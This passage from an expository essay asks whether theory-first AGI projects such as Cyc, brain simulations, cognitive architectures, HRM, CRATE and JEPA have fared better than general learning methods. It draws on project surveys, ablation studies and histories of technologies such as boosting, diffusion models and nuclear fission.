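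The test for being active was also lenient. A project passed if it had a single visible update between 2018 and 2020, even if the update was only a change to a website or the project had since closed. Uber AI Labs counted as active in 2020, although Uber shut it down that year.

The yearly loss mostly reflects how long people keep working on a project under the same name, and none of these figures measures success. Cyc is listed as active in both surveys, but it never learned by reading as Lenat had hoped. A project can also disappear from the list without failing. Maluuba, a Canadian language company, dropped off because Microsoft bought it and absorbed its staff. Several university projects stopped when their leaders moved or retired, and the leader of one, Alice in Wonderland, started another, Animats, which is on the 2020 list.

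### The four largest projects

The 2020 survey put four projects in its largest size class, for teams of roughly 50 or more full-time people: Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project set out to simulate the brain in detail, while DeepMind and OpenAI relied on general learning methods, though DeepMind also drew on neuroscience. By 2026 both brain projects had ended, leaving tools for neuroscientists, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were selling some of the most general AI systems available.

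Four cases are weak evidence, even with such a striking difference in outcome. If the approach made no difference and two of the four projects were going to succeed anyway, there would still be a one in six chance that those two were the learning projects. Markram also founded both brain projects, so they are closer to one failure than to two.

Money is another possible explanation, though there was no obvious funding gap at the start. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, OpenAI's founders pledged $1 billion, about as much as the European Commission had planned for the Human Brain Project. Microsoft invested another $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, although a purchase price is not a research budget. The large gap came later, when OpenAI and Google spent far more on computing than any brain project ever received. That spending helped produce the result,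 but it came partly because investors had already seen the models improve. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the approach from the effect of the budget.

DeepMind's success is also partly due to Google Brain, another Google laboratory, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer. Google merged the two in 2023. The 2020 survey excluded Google Brain because the laboratory focused on narrow AI.

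### The larger projects in 2026

Following the listed projects further requires a rule for choosing them, because otherwise the selection would favor memorable ones. The table below includes all 19 projects that the 2020 survey rated medium or larger. Size is a sensible criterion because the surveys were most complete for large projects. The wider search in 2020 found 24 more projects that had been active in 2017 and still were, but only one, Graphen, was medium-sized, and none was larger.

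This is a partial count made for this reference. It sorts the projects by approach, using the three-question test, and by the best outcome each had reached by December 2026.

| Approach | General success | Narrow success | No lasting result | No grade yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-first (10) | 0 | 7: ACT-R, Blue Brain, Cyc, Human Brain Project, LIDA, Soar, Vicarious | 1: OpenCog | 2: Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, SingularityNET |
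| Not theory-first (4) | 2: DeepMind, OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 2: Microsoft Research AI, NNAISENSE |
| Mixed or unclear (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5: CommAI, GoodAI, Graphen, Sanctuary AI, Uber AI Labs |

Three of the narrow successes are new here. ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon University, and Soar, from the University of Michigan, are computer models of human thinking that date back decades. ACT-R became a standard research tool, and its website listed 110 collaborating institutions. The company SoarTech sells applications of Soar, and its customers include the research laboratories of the US Air Force, Army and Navy. LIDA, from the University of Memphis, is a weaker case because its grade depends on the same group's earlier program, IDA, which the US Navy used to help assign jobs.

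A useful product still counts after its project ends, so these grades would change only if one of the ten theory-first projects had since produced a generally capable system. The leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models did not come from any of them.

Projects with empty grades did not necessarily fail. SingularityNET's main research effort, Hyperon, is unfinished, and the count covers the other eight ungraded projects only up to 2020. NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, offered neural networks for controlling industrial processes, which would be a narrow success if factories used them. Uber AI Labs closed, but other builders may have adopted its methods. Grading Microsoft Research AI and Facebook's CommAI would also require deciding how much credit a laboratory deserves for language models that other teams in the same company built or paid for.

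Some of the classifications are also debatable. DeepMind's matters most, because DeepMind is one of only two general successes. If it counts as a theory-first program that switched, the theory-first group has one success, achieved after the switch. The ten theory-first projects are also not all independent, since Markram and Goertzel were each behind two of them.

The second row is probably the least representative. The survey excluded most deep learning, so the row omits many laboratories that used general methods and never came near general intelligence, as well as some that succeeded, including Anthropic, which started in 2021. Two successes among four projects is therefore weak evidence of how often general learning methods work. The first row is better evidence because the survey was designed to find that kind of project.

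### Forty years of cognitive architectures

ACT-R, Soar and LIDA are cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a proposal for the parts of a mind, such as memory, attention and the way it chooses actions, that are supposed to stay the same from task to task while its knowledge changes. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) examined 84 of these systems and more than 900 projects that used them.

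More than a third of those projects reproduced psychological experiments. Researchers using ACT-R, for example, built a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one rod to another, and compared it with brain scans of people solving the same puzzle. In work of this kind, a program that never made mistakes would be a poor model, because people make them. An architecture can be a good theory of human thinking without being a very capable machine, and many of the builders would be satisfied with that.

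Nearly a quarter of the projects involved robots, mostly in laboratories. Only one architecture, RCS, had industrial uses in robotics, including crane operation and an automated stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service. Outside robotics, engineers used architectures to estimate the workload of Apache helicopter crews, and Soar flew simulated aircraft in military exercises. Boeing's system for retrieving part designs was based on ART, a brain-inspired architecture.

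Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that none of the 84 systems came close to supporting even the limited set of abilities they reviewed. Almost half had no vision, and only seven supported any form of creativity. Most could not carry what they had learned from one task to the next, so researchers built a separate model or supplied new settings or knowledge for each task. This was a serious weakness because the same machinery was supposed to work for everything. A rare exception was SPA, a model built from simulated neurons, which could do eight unrelated tasks without adjustment.

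Of the 84 architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey, 49 (58 percent) were still active, and their average age was about 15 years. Both figures overstate the health of the field, because the survey generally included only working systems with several published papers and at least one practical application, which left out projects that failed quietly. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that about 300 architectures existed in total and that at least a third were active. Readers also can't work out from the survey how often an architecture finds a practical use, because nearly all of the 84 needed one to be included.

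The choice of rule also affects individual cases. Kotseruba and Tsotsos excluded large brain simulations and noted that Cyc made no claim to general intelligence, but Fitzgerald and colleagues counted Cyc as an AGI project. Removing Cyc and the two brain projects from the table would cut the number of narrow successes among theory-first projects from seven to four and leave the number of general successes at zero.

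Purely symbolic architectures were most popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, whereas most architectures that appeared after 2000 combined symbols with learned, brain-like components. Soar itself added non-symbolic parts. Testing did not improve as the designs changed. From the early 1990s to 2017, researchers kept ending their papers with calls for trials in more realistic settings, but few of those trials took place. Without them, builders had no good way of knowing whether a revision had made a system more intelligent.

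Kotseruba and Tsotsos also left out deep learning, because it had succeeded only in limited domains and offered no unified model of the mind. They expected it to play "some role" in future cognitive architectures. Their judgement was reasonable in 2016, but anyone using their list to choose the likeliest route to general intelligence would have missed deep learning, the route that worked.

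## Direct tests of theory-derived designs against general methods

Case histories and surveys rarely separate the effect of a theory from the effect of a budget, but experiments can do this better. Researchers can build one system with the feature the theory proposes and one without it, give both the same task with similar data and computing power, and compare the scores. Few theory-derived designs have been tested this way, and the results are less one-sided than the case histories.

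### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument that such ingredients rarely help for long. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A researcher who treats the computing budget as fixed can do little except add human knowledge. This helps at first, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and a general method that can use it pulls ahead.

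Sutton gave four cases. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through huge numbers of positions, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods were beating systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s. In vision, learned features replaced the edge and shape detectors engineers had designed.

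Sutton chose these four cases after their outcomes were known, and in all of them it is easy to check whether the machine got it right. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson but asks how wide a range of problems search and learning can solve.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in 2019 that the winning methods also contained plenty of human design. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard method in vision. Its designers made it apply the same small detector at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately to recognize a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right. AlphaZero also came with the rules of each game and a search procedure chosen by its designers. Sutton had partly allowed for this by mentioning convolution in his essay as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks still build in.

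A year later, Google researchers tested how much that idea helped. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches and has to learn almost everything about how the patches relate. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but with 300 million it did at least as well and took less computing power to train. Brooks was right that general methods contain structure, but this result also supports Sutton, because the built-in structure mattered less once there was enough data to learn it.

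Sutton himself doubts that language models fit his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also use a great deal of human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, a forecast that is still unresolved. But how the knowledge got in matters for the comparison with theory-first programs. Lenat's staff wrote Cyc's rules by hand to fit a theory, whereas a general learning method extracts a language model's knowledge from whatever people happened to write.

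### A brain-inspired model, taken apart

In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a neural network inspired by how the brain processes information at several speeds. A slow module plans and a fast module works out the details. The two exchange information several times to produce a draft answer. An outer loop feeds the draft back in for more rounds until the model outputs a stop signal.

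Sapient tested HRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 41 percent with only 27 million parameters. The foundation that runs the benchmark then tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 percent, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 2 percent.

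ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes what happened when the foundation's researchers changed parts of the system, one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM, and equal to it when neither refines its draft |
| Refine the draft once instead of never | 13 points higher |
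| Allow eight rounds instead of one | About double |
| Train only on the example pairs of the test puzzles, without 560 other puzzles | 31 percent instead of 41 |
| Make 30 altered copies of each training puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4 points of the best score |

Replacing the modules directly tests the theory, and the hierarchy added little. Even the 5-point gap may overstate its value, because HRM used more computing power than the transformer, and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. Most of the score came from the outer loop and from training on example pairs from the same puzzles the model later had to solve. The Universal Transformer, an earlier design from ordinary machine learning, already had a similar loop, so the loop's contribution is weak evidence for the theory, even though a defender could call it brain-like because connections in the brain also run in loops.

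*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the biological rationale for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and replaced its two modules with one network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and it solved 87.4 percent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55.0 percent for HRM. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks on the same Sudoku puzzles. The two transformers that repeatedly refined their answers did about as well as HRM, and one of them solved slightly more puzzles. The two networks that did not refine their answers got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

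Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with HRM's modules while it was solving puzzles. On Sudoku, the slow module held the emerging solution, as the theory would suggest, but on mazes the fast module held it. If one module did the planning and the other carried out the plan, the plan should stay in the same module for both kinds of puzzle.

Part of the original idea may still be right. TRM uses a single network but keeps two sets of numbers in memory, one for the current answer and one for the reasoning behind it. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them, the Sudoku score fell to 71.9 percent. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, attribute the drop to memorisation. In their runs, a simple merged version solved more than 99 percent of its training puzzles but at most 57.4 percent of new ones.

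Their solution was to keep one set of numbers but let each number change at its own speed:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a \cdot \text{new output}$$

The number is replaced at every step if $a = 1$, but keeps about 98 percent of its old value if $a = 1/49$, the slowest speed used for Sudoku. The answer comes only from the slower half of the model, so a guess must persist for a while before it can reach the output. With the same data, parameters and computing power, this version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 8.4 points on a collection of pencil puzzles, and matched it on mazes. Working at several speeds does seem to help, as Sapient had believed, but the benefit seems to come from preventing memorisation, and engineers had used networks with several speeds long before HRM.

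Sapient has since applied the design to language. In its launch announcement, Sapient Intelligence (2026) said that its one-billion-parameter model, HRM-Text, needed up to 1,000 times fewer tokens (pieces of text) than leading models. The accompanying paper, *HRM-Text* (2026), compares HRM with several kinds of transformer at equal training compute. It reports that a TRM-style model, which uses one shared network for the fast and slow steps, did worse than HRM. This reverses the puzzle results, so separate modules may be more useful for language. However, Sapient ran the test itself. It also trained the model on text arranged as tasks, so the 1,000-fold figure is not a like-for-like comparison.

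### ARC-AGI scores by type of method

ARC-AGI has attracted entries from almost every school of thought. The table gives scores for designs with very different origins.

| Design | Where the idea came from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Brain-inspired hierarchy | 32% | 2% |
| BDH-CQ | Brain-inspired memory | 29.5% | not reported |
| CompressARC | The theory that the shortest description is best | 20–34% | 4% |
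| TRM | HRM with the biology removed | 45% | 8% |
| SOAR | A language model that writes programs and trains on its own attempts | up to 52% | not reported |
| Leading language models | Scaling | not compared here | 70–80% |

The scores for CompressARC and SOAR come from ARC Prize, and those for the leading language models come from *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an online book. The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles. HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, for example, while BDH-CQ's score is for public ones.

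Of the methods listed, CompressARC is the closest to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. It searches for the most compact description of one puzzle at a time. Scoring 20 percent or more without any earlier training shows that the principle has some force, but CompressARC is far behind the leading models on ARC-AGI-2. Those models also had vastly more data and compute, so the table ranks methods as their builders funded them and is only weak evidence of which idea would do best with equal resources.

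The smaller designs compare better on cost. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), from the company Pathway, reports that its model solves puzzles for $0.0007 each. A small OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored 34.2 percent at $0.04 per puzzle, and even after OpenAI cut its prices by 80 percent, it cost about 11 times as much as BDH-CQ. But Pathway compared the hardware cost it calculated for its own model with the price OpenAI charges customers. It had also trained BDH-CQ specifically on this kind of puzzle, whereas Luna is a general-purpose model. Outsiders can't tell whether the brain-inspired memory makes BDH-CQ cheap, because Pathway keeps the model's exact dimensions and update rules secret, and its evaluation doesn't include an ordinary transformer with the same training.

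Narrow training also limits where these designs can compete. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code that it must have seen in training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. This benchmark puts the solver into an unfamiliar game with no examples or instructions, according to the software company Noqta, so HRM in its published form could not enter.

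### A transformer derived from a coding principle

HRM's designers took inspiration from the brain, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Yi Ma of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues were much stricter. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), Yu, Buchanan and colleagues started from a formula for what a good internal representation should look like and derived each layer of the network from it. They called the result CRATE. In simplified form, the network should maximise

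$$R(Z) - R^c(Z) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0$$

- $Z$ is the network's representation of the image, one list of numbers for each patch.
- $R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to store all the patches together at a fixed precision. A large value means that the representation keeps different things apart.
- $R^c(Z)$ is the number of bits needed if similar patches share a code. A small value means that each kind of content is compact.
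- $\lVert Z \rVert_0$ counts the numbers that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise them, so the network prefers to describe each patch with a few active features.

Each layer takes one step that lowers $R^c$ and another that makes the representation sparser. The first step closely resembles attention, the transformer's central operation, in which each patch gathers information from related patches. The theory led to something close to what engineers had found by trial and error six years earlier.

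On ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs, a CRATE model with 22.8 million parameters scored 70.8 percent, while an ordinary vision transformer with 22.1 million scored 72.4 percent. That gap is small for a network whose every step has a stated purpose, and CRATE had the advantage that its internal features were easier to interpret. But making CRATE more than three times as large raised its score by only half a percentage point.

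Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, tackled this problem by widening the sparse step, letting it use separate parameters for reading and writing, and adding a shortcut around it. All three changes made the layer more like the corresponding part of an ordinary transformer. With these changes and more training data, their largest model reached 85.1 percent, about the level of Google's original large vision transformer, though the training set-ups differed. The principle produced a good network, but the ordinary design had reached that level earlier, and CRATE needed some of its features to do the same.

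### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The strongest experimental result for a theory-derived design comes from Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argued that a system wastes effort if it tries to predict every detail of what it will see. For example, it can't predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and it doesn't need to. JEPA hides part of an image or video and predicts an abstract summary of the missing part, which another copy of the network produces. A generative model instead predicts the missing pixels.

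Assran and colleagues at Meta tested the difference in 2023 with I-JEPA, a version for still images. They trained two otherwise similar networks, one to predict summaries and one to predict pixels, and measured how well each classified photographs using 1 percent of the usual labels. The network that predicted summaries scored 66.9 percent, and the one that predicted pixels scored 40.7 percent despite training for longer. The gap was much smaller against the masked autoencoder, the best-known pixel method. In a test with all the labels, I-JEPA scored 79.3 percent after 300 passes through the training images, and the masked autoencoder scored 77.2 percent after 1,600.

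Garrido and colleagues, also mostly at Meta, tested something closer to common sense in 2025. They showed models pairs of videos in which one was physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured which video the model predicted less accurately. A JEPA model made larger errors on the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on one benchmark, while a model that predicted pixels did little better than chance. The publication Transformer reports that a robot using a later version, V-JEPA 2, could move specific objects on command without having seen them before.

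These results support LeCun's argument, because he gave his reason in advance and the experiments tested it directly. But Meta's researchers ran most of the comparisons while Meta was backing the approach, and pixel prediction has kept improving. In late 2024, Carreira and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled masked autoencoders for video up to 22 billion parameters and found steady gains at judging depth and tracking objects, tasks where fine detail matters. JEPA may discard information that some tasks need. It also has no comparable record in language, where the most general systems so far all came from predicting raw text.

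JEPA is still a neural network that learns from large amounts of data. LeCun's theory determines what the network predicts and leaves almost everything else to learning, which may be why JEPA has done better than designs based on theories that specify more.

### Where progress in language models came from

Language models improved partly because companies spent more on compute and partly because researchers found better algorithms. If many of those algorithms had come from theory, theory would deserve much of the credit even for scaling.

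In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of better algorithms and more compute. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that treats better algorithms as extra compute. The compute needed to reach a given score halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, an algorithm from three years later needs about a twentieth of the compute ($2^{36/8} \approx 23$). Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement.

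Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which algorithms produced the efficiency gain of about 22,000 times implied by the earlier estimate. They removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Other published improvements contributed a further gain of less than 10 times. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing older recurrent networks with transformers, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In total, they could explain a gain of 6,930 times.

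The origins of the main algorithms are well documented, though neither study sorts algorithms by origin. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer were working on translation and wanted a network that could process a whole sentence in parallel. DeepMind researchers worked out how to balance a model's size against its training data by training more than 400 models and fitting curves to the results. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, published a widely used improvement to its layers in 2020, offered no explanation and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Mathematical theory helped with some matters, such as how to adjust training settings for larger networks, but none of the advances described here came from a theory of intelligence.

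In *Theory-Free Takeoff* (2026), Harry Law argues that AI progresses through trial and error and doesn't need scientific revolutions. The evidence about language models largely supports him. His claim fits JEPA less well, because JEPA started from an argument about what is worth predicting, which measurements later supported. The claim also depends on what counts as theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a theory of how neural networks train is already emerging. *Quick Paper Review*, an online response, agrees that there is reason for hope but finds few cases where theory has made new predictions, and suggests that its main practical use may be rules for training settings. If such a theory matures, it will explain machines that people have already built by other means, so it would not vindicate the theory-first approach.

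### Designs that nobody has tested at scale

All these comparisons are limited because researchers can afford to test an unusual design only at a small size, and its ranking there may not hold at a larger one. The vision transformer performed worse than convolutional networks when trained on a million images but better when trained on 300 million. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with language models, where researchers would have greatly underestimated the transformer from a small test.

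A small difference in the rate of improvement can cause this. Suppose design A's error falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.05}$ and design B's as $1.2 \times C^{-0.06}$. With one unit of compute, B makes 20 percent more errors than A. With 1,000 units it still makes 12 percent more, and most laboratories would have dropped it by then. B overtakes A only when the budget exceeds about 83 million units ($1.2^{100}$).

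Supporters of new designs can reasonably say that their designs have not yet been fully tested. Oliver Cameron, whose company builds world models, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose versions are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Few people who saw GPT-2 in 2019 foresaw how capable much larger models like it would become. World models may be harder to improve that much, because first-person video of ordinary tasks is much scarcer than text.

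But anyone can make this argument for any design that has done badly. It becomes testable if the builders publish results at several sizes. In the example above, B's disadvantage shrinks from 20 to 12 percent, so a careful observer could see the gap closing long before B caught up. The first CRATE would have looked hopeless by this standard, since tripling its size gained so little. The revised version scaled much better, but only after its designers had loosened part of what the theory prescribed.

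## Theories that did produce working technology

Some theories have led to widely used technology, both inside and outside AI. JEPA is a recent theory that improved a machine that still learns from data, and there are older examples with longer track records.

### Boosting

Boosting combines many poor predictors into a good one. It began as a question in learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can learn from examples. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether someone who has a method that always does slightly better than guessing can turn it into one that is almost always right. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that this is possible. In 1995 he and Yoav Freund presented a practical version, AdaBoost:

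1. Train a simple rule on a set of examples.
2. Give more weight to the examples it got wrong, until they make up half of the total weight.
3. Train another rule on the reweighted examples, and repeat.
4. Let all the rules vote, with more votes for the more accurate ones.

Suppose the first rule gets three examples out of ten wrong. After the reweighting, those three count as much as the other seven together. The same rule would do no better than guessing, so the next rule has to be different. If every rule is right on at least 60 percent of the examples by weight, the theory guarantees that after 300 rounds the vote will get fewer than 0.3 percent of the training examples wrong ($e^{-2 \times 0.1^2 \times 300} \approx 0.0025$).

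Experiments then showed that the vote often kept improving on new examples as more rules were added, even after it was perfect on the old ones. The theory had not predicted this, and adding rules should eventually have made the vote worse. Schapire and others found an explanation afterwards. By 2001, about ten years after the proof, Paul Viola and Michael Jones were using boosting to detect faces in live video. "XGBoost: A Scalable Tree Boosting System" (2016) reported that 17 of the 29 winning entries published by the competition site Kaggle in 2015 had used XGBoost, a popular boosting program.

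### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning took much longer to spread. It grew partly out of a psychological theory that animals learn when events surprise them. The program adjusts its prediction $V$ for a situation $s$ as soon as it sees the next situation, $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $r$ is any reward received on the way, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent, and at 60 percent one move later. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting, it raises the earlier estimate to 51 percent without waiting for the game to end.

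Sutton published the general method of temporal-difference learning in 1988, and by 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used it to train a strong backgammon program. But the method could become unstable when combined with neural networks, and the theory offered no general fix. DeepMind's Atari system, published in its final form in 2015, addressed the problem in practice by training on random samples of its past experience and by taking its training targets from a second copy of the network that was updated only occasionally.

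OpenAI later used temporal-difference errors in the reinforcement learning that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Some newer training methods don't use them, so even a component that worked may be replaceable.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the idea from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and disorder. A computer can add random noise to a photograph in small steps until only noise is left, much as a drop of ink spreads through water until its shape is gone. If the steps are small enough, each reverse step has a simple mathematical form that a neural network can learn.

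For a single pixel with original value $x_0$, the noisy value is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $a$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the picture dissolves. If $x_0 = 0.8$, $a = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noisy value is about 1.27. A network that correctly guesses the noise can work backwards to 0.8. In practice its guesses are only roughly right, so the model removes a little noise, guesses again and repeats.

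The first pictures from diffusion models were unimpressive. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and two colleagues at Berkeley trained the network to predict the noise and dropped the weights that the theory assigned to the different steps. Dropping the weights cut a common measure of error on a standard set of small photographs from about 13.5 to 3.2. The theoretically correct weights still compressed images better, but most users cared more about picture quality. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion brought the method to a mass audience in 2022, seven years after the original paper.

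### Settings for larger networks

The fourth example is about the learning rate, which controls how much a network's connections change in each training step. A rate that works for a small network may ruin the training of a large one, and trying dozens of rates is too expensive when a model costs millions of dollars to train.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied mathematically what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide. Each unit adds up signals from the whole layer before it, and a training step shifts those signals in related directions, so the total change grows with the width. For the most common training method, dividing the inner layers' learning rate by 16 when the network becomes 16 times as wide offsets this growth.

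In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned the settings of a model with 40 million parameters, adjusted them by their rules, and used them to train a model with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. A year later the chip company Cerebras used the rules for public language models. Companies adopted the rules quickly because the theory solved a problem they were already spending money on.

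The proof covers only width. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that the settings also carried over, within limits, to deeper networks and longer training. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind found that a more conventional set-up could do even better if each layer had the right learning rate, so the theory had identified a real problem but not the only solution.

### Parts and whole minds

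In all four cases, the theory answered a limited question. Sutton and Barto hoped to explain intelligence more generally, but people could use temporal-difference learning without accepting the rest of their views. Lenat's theory of common sense, by contrast, needed the rules, the inference engines and the later learning to work together.

Suppose a design depends on ten separate ideas, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If any one failure ruins the design, its chance of success is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. Someone who borrows just one of the ideas has an 80 percent chance of success. Real ideas are not independent, and builders can repair some failures, but borrowing one idea is still less risky than building the whole design.

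These methods make "contributed part" a more plausible outcome for a theory-led venture than it would seem from the case histories alone. They do not make general success more likely, because three of the four did not come from attempts to build general intelligence. They also cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because the list includes only methods that worked and omits the many results that learning theorists have proved but no engineer uses.

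### Two attempts to count

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much new technology owes to basic research, and reached nearly opposite answers.

The Defense Department did the first of these studies. Its teams searched 20 weapon systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo aircraft, for scientific or technical advances that earlier equipment lacked. They traced each advance back to "events", meaning new ideas and the work that tested them. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, reports 710 events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who had led the project, classified 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science in a 1967 article in *Science*. Only 0.3 percent, or about two events, came from undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

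The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES, responded to Hindsight's early results. It concluded that every innovation it examined had originated in research without a practical mission.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly compared with earlier versions | Magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (trapping unstable molecules in frozen gas) |
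| Period | Since 1945 | Back to the 1850s |
| Share from research with no practical mission | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

The most obvious reason TRACES and Hindsight disagree is that they covered different periods. TRACES followed ferrites from crystal chemistry in 1895 to their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Hindsight would have missed most of that history. Basic research in the TRACES cases peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and even Hindsight's analysts found that undirected research sometimes took 20 years or more to be used in a weapon.

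However, a longer period might not have reversed Hindsight's result. For its systems, the number of events fell steadily going back from about five years before development, with no sign of a large group just outside the limit. Some of that fall may be because older work is harder to find.

The agencies also studied different things, and an improved missile needs less new science than the first electron microscope. TRACES stopped at the first version of each innovation, so it left out later engineering. Both studies counted events without weighting them by importance, so the transistor could count for no more than a minor improvement to a component.

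Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results in advance. The foundation had a motive, because it existed largely to fund the research that Hindsight seemed to devalue. But the Defense Department was also judging research it had paid for.

Hindsight's report was more favorable to theory than its headline figure. It warned that the study had not examined the role of basic science, and noted that engineers learned Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students. It also singled out four groups of scientific events that many weapons relied on, one of them information and filter theory. Most of that work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced.

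Even with a theory, builders still had a lot to discover during construction. Planners started work on the LANCE missile after being assured that the necessary knowledge was already available, but about 41 percent of its research events occurred after development began.

Neither study gives a base rate. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, points out that such studies usually work backwards from successes, partly because research sponsors have little interest in projects that failed. If an invention used seven results from basic research and three from applied research, basic research would get 70 percent of the credit. But if the seven came from 700 basic projects and the three from 30 applied ones, a basic project had a 1 percent chance of contributing and an applied project a 10 percent chance. To estimate a new project's chances, we need to know how many others were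 tried.

### Nuclear fission and the steam engine

Nuclear energy is probably the best example of theory leading quickly to a powerful machine. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an element released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself. He did not know which element would do this, and some of his early candidates were wrong.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and unexpectedly found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, like a stretched drop of liquid. They calculated that the fragments together weighed less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass. By Einstein's $E = mc^2$, that difference is equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts, an enormous amount of energy for a single atom.

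Enrico Fermi's team had a working reactor in Chicago less than four years after fission was discovered. They knew from theory that they had to measure the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If this number is 1.01, the reaction grows about 2.7 times in 100 generations. If it is 0.99, the reaction shrinks by nearly two thirds. Fermi's team measured it in smaller piles of uranium and graphite before building the full reactor. By 1945 the physicists were so confident in their uranium bomb that the United States used it without a full test.

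Even the theory of nuclear fission was incomplete. When the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up in 1944, it shut itself down because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing too many neutrons. It could run at full power only because cautious engineers had left room for extra fuel. The history of fission therefore supports starting with a theory if people can test it at each stage.

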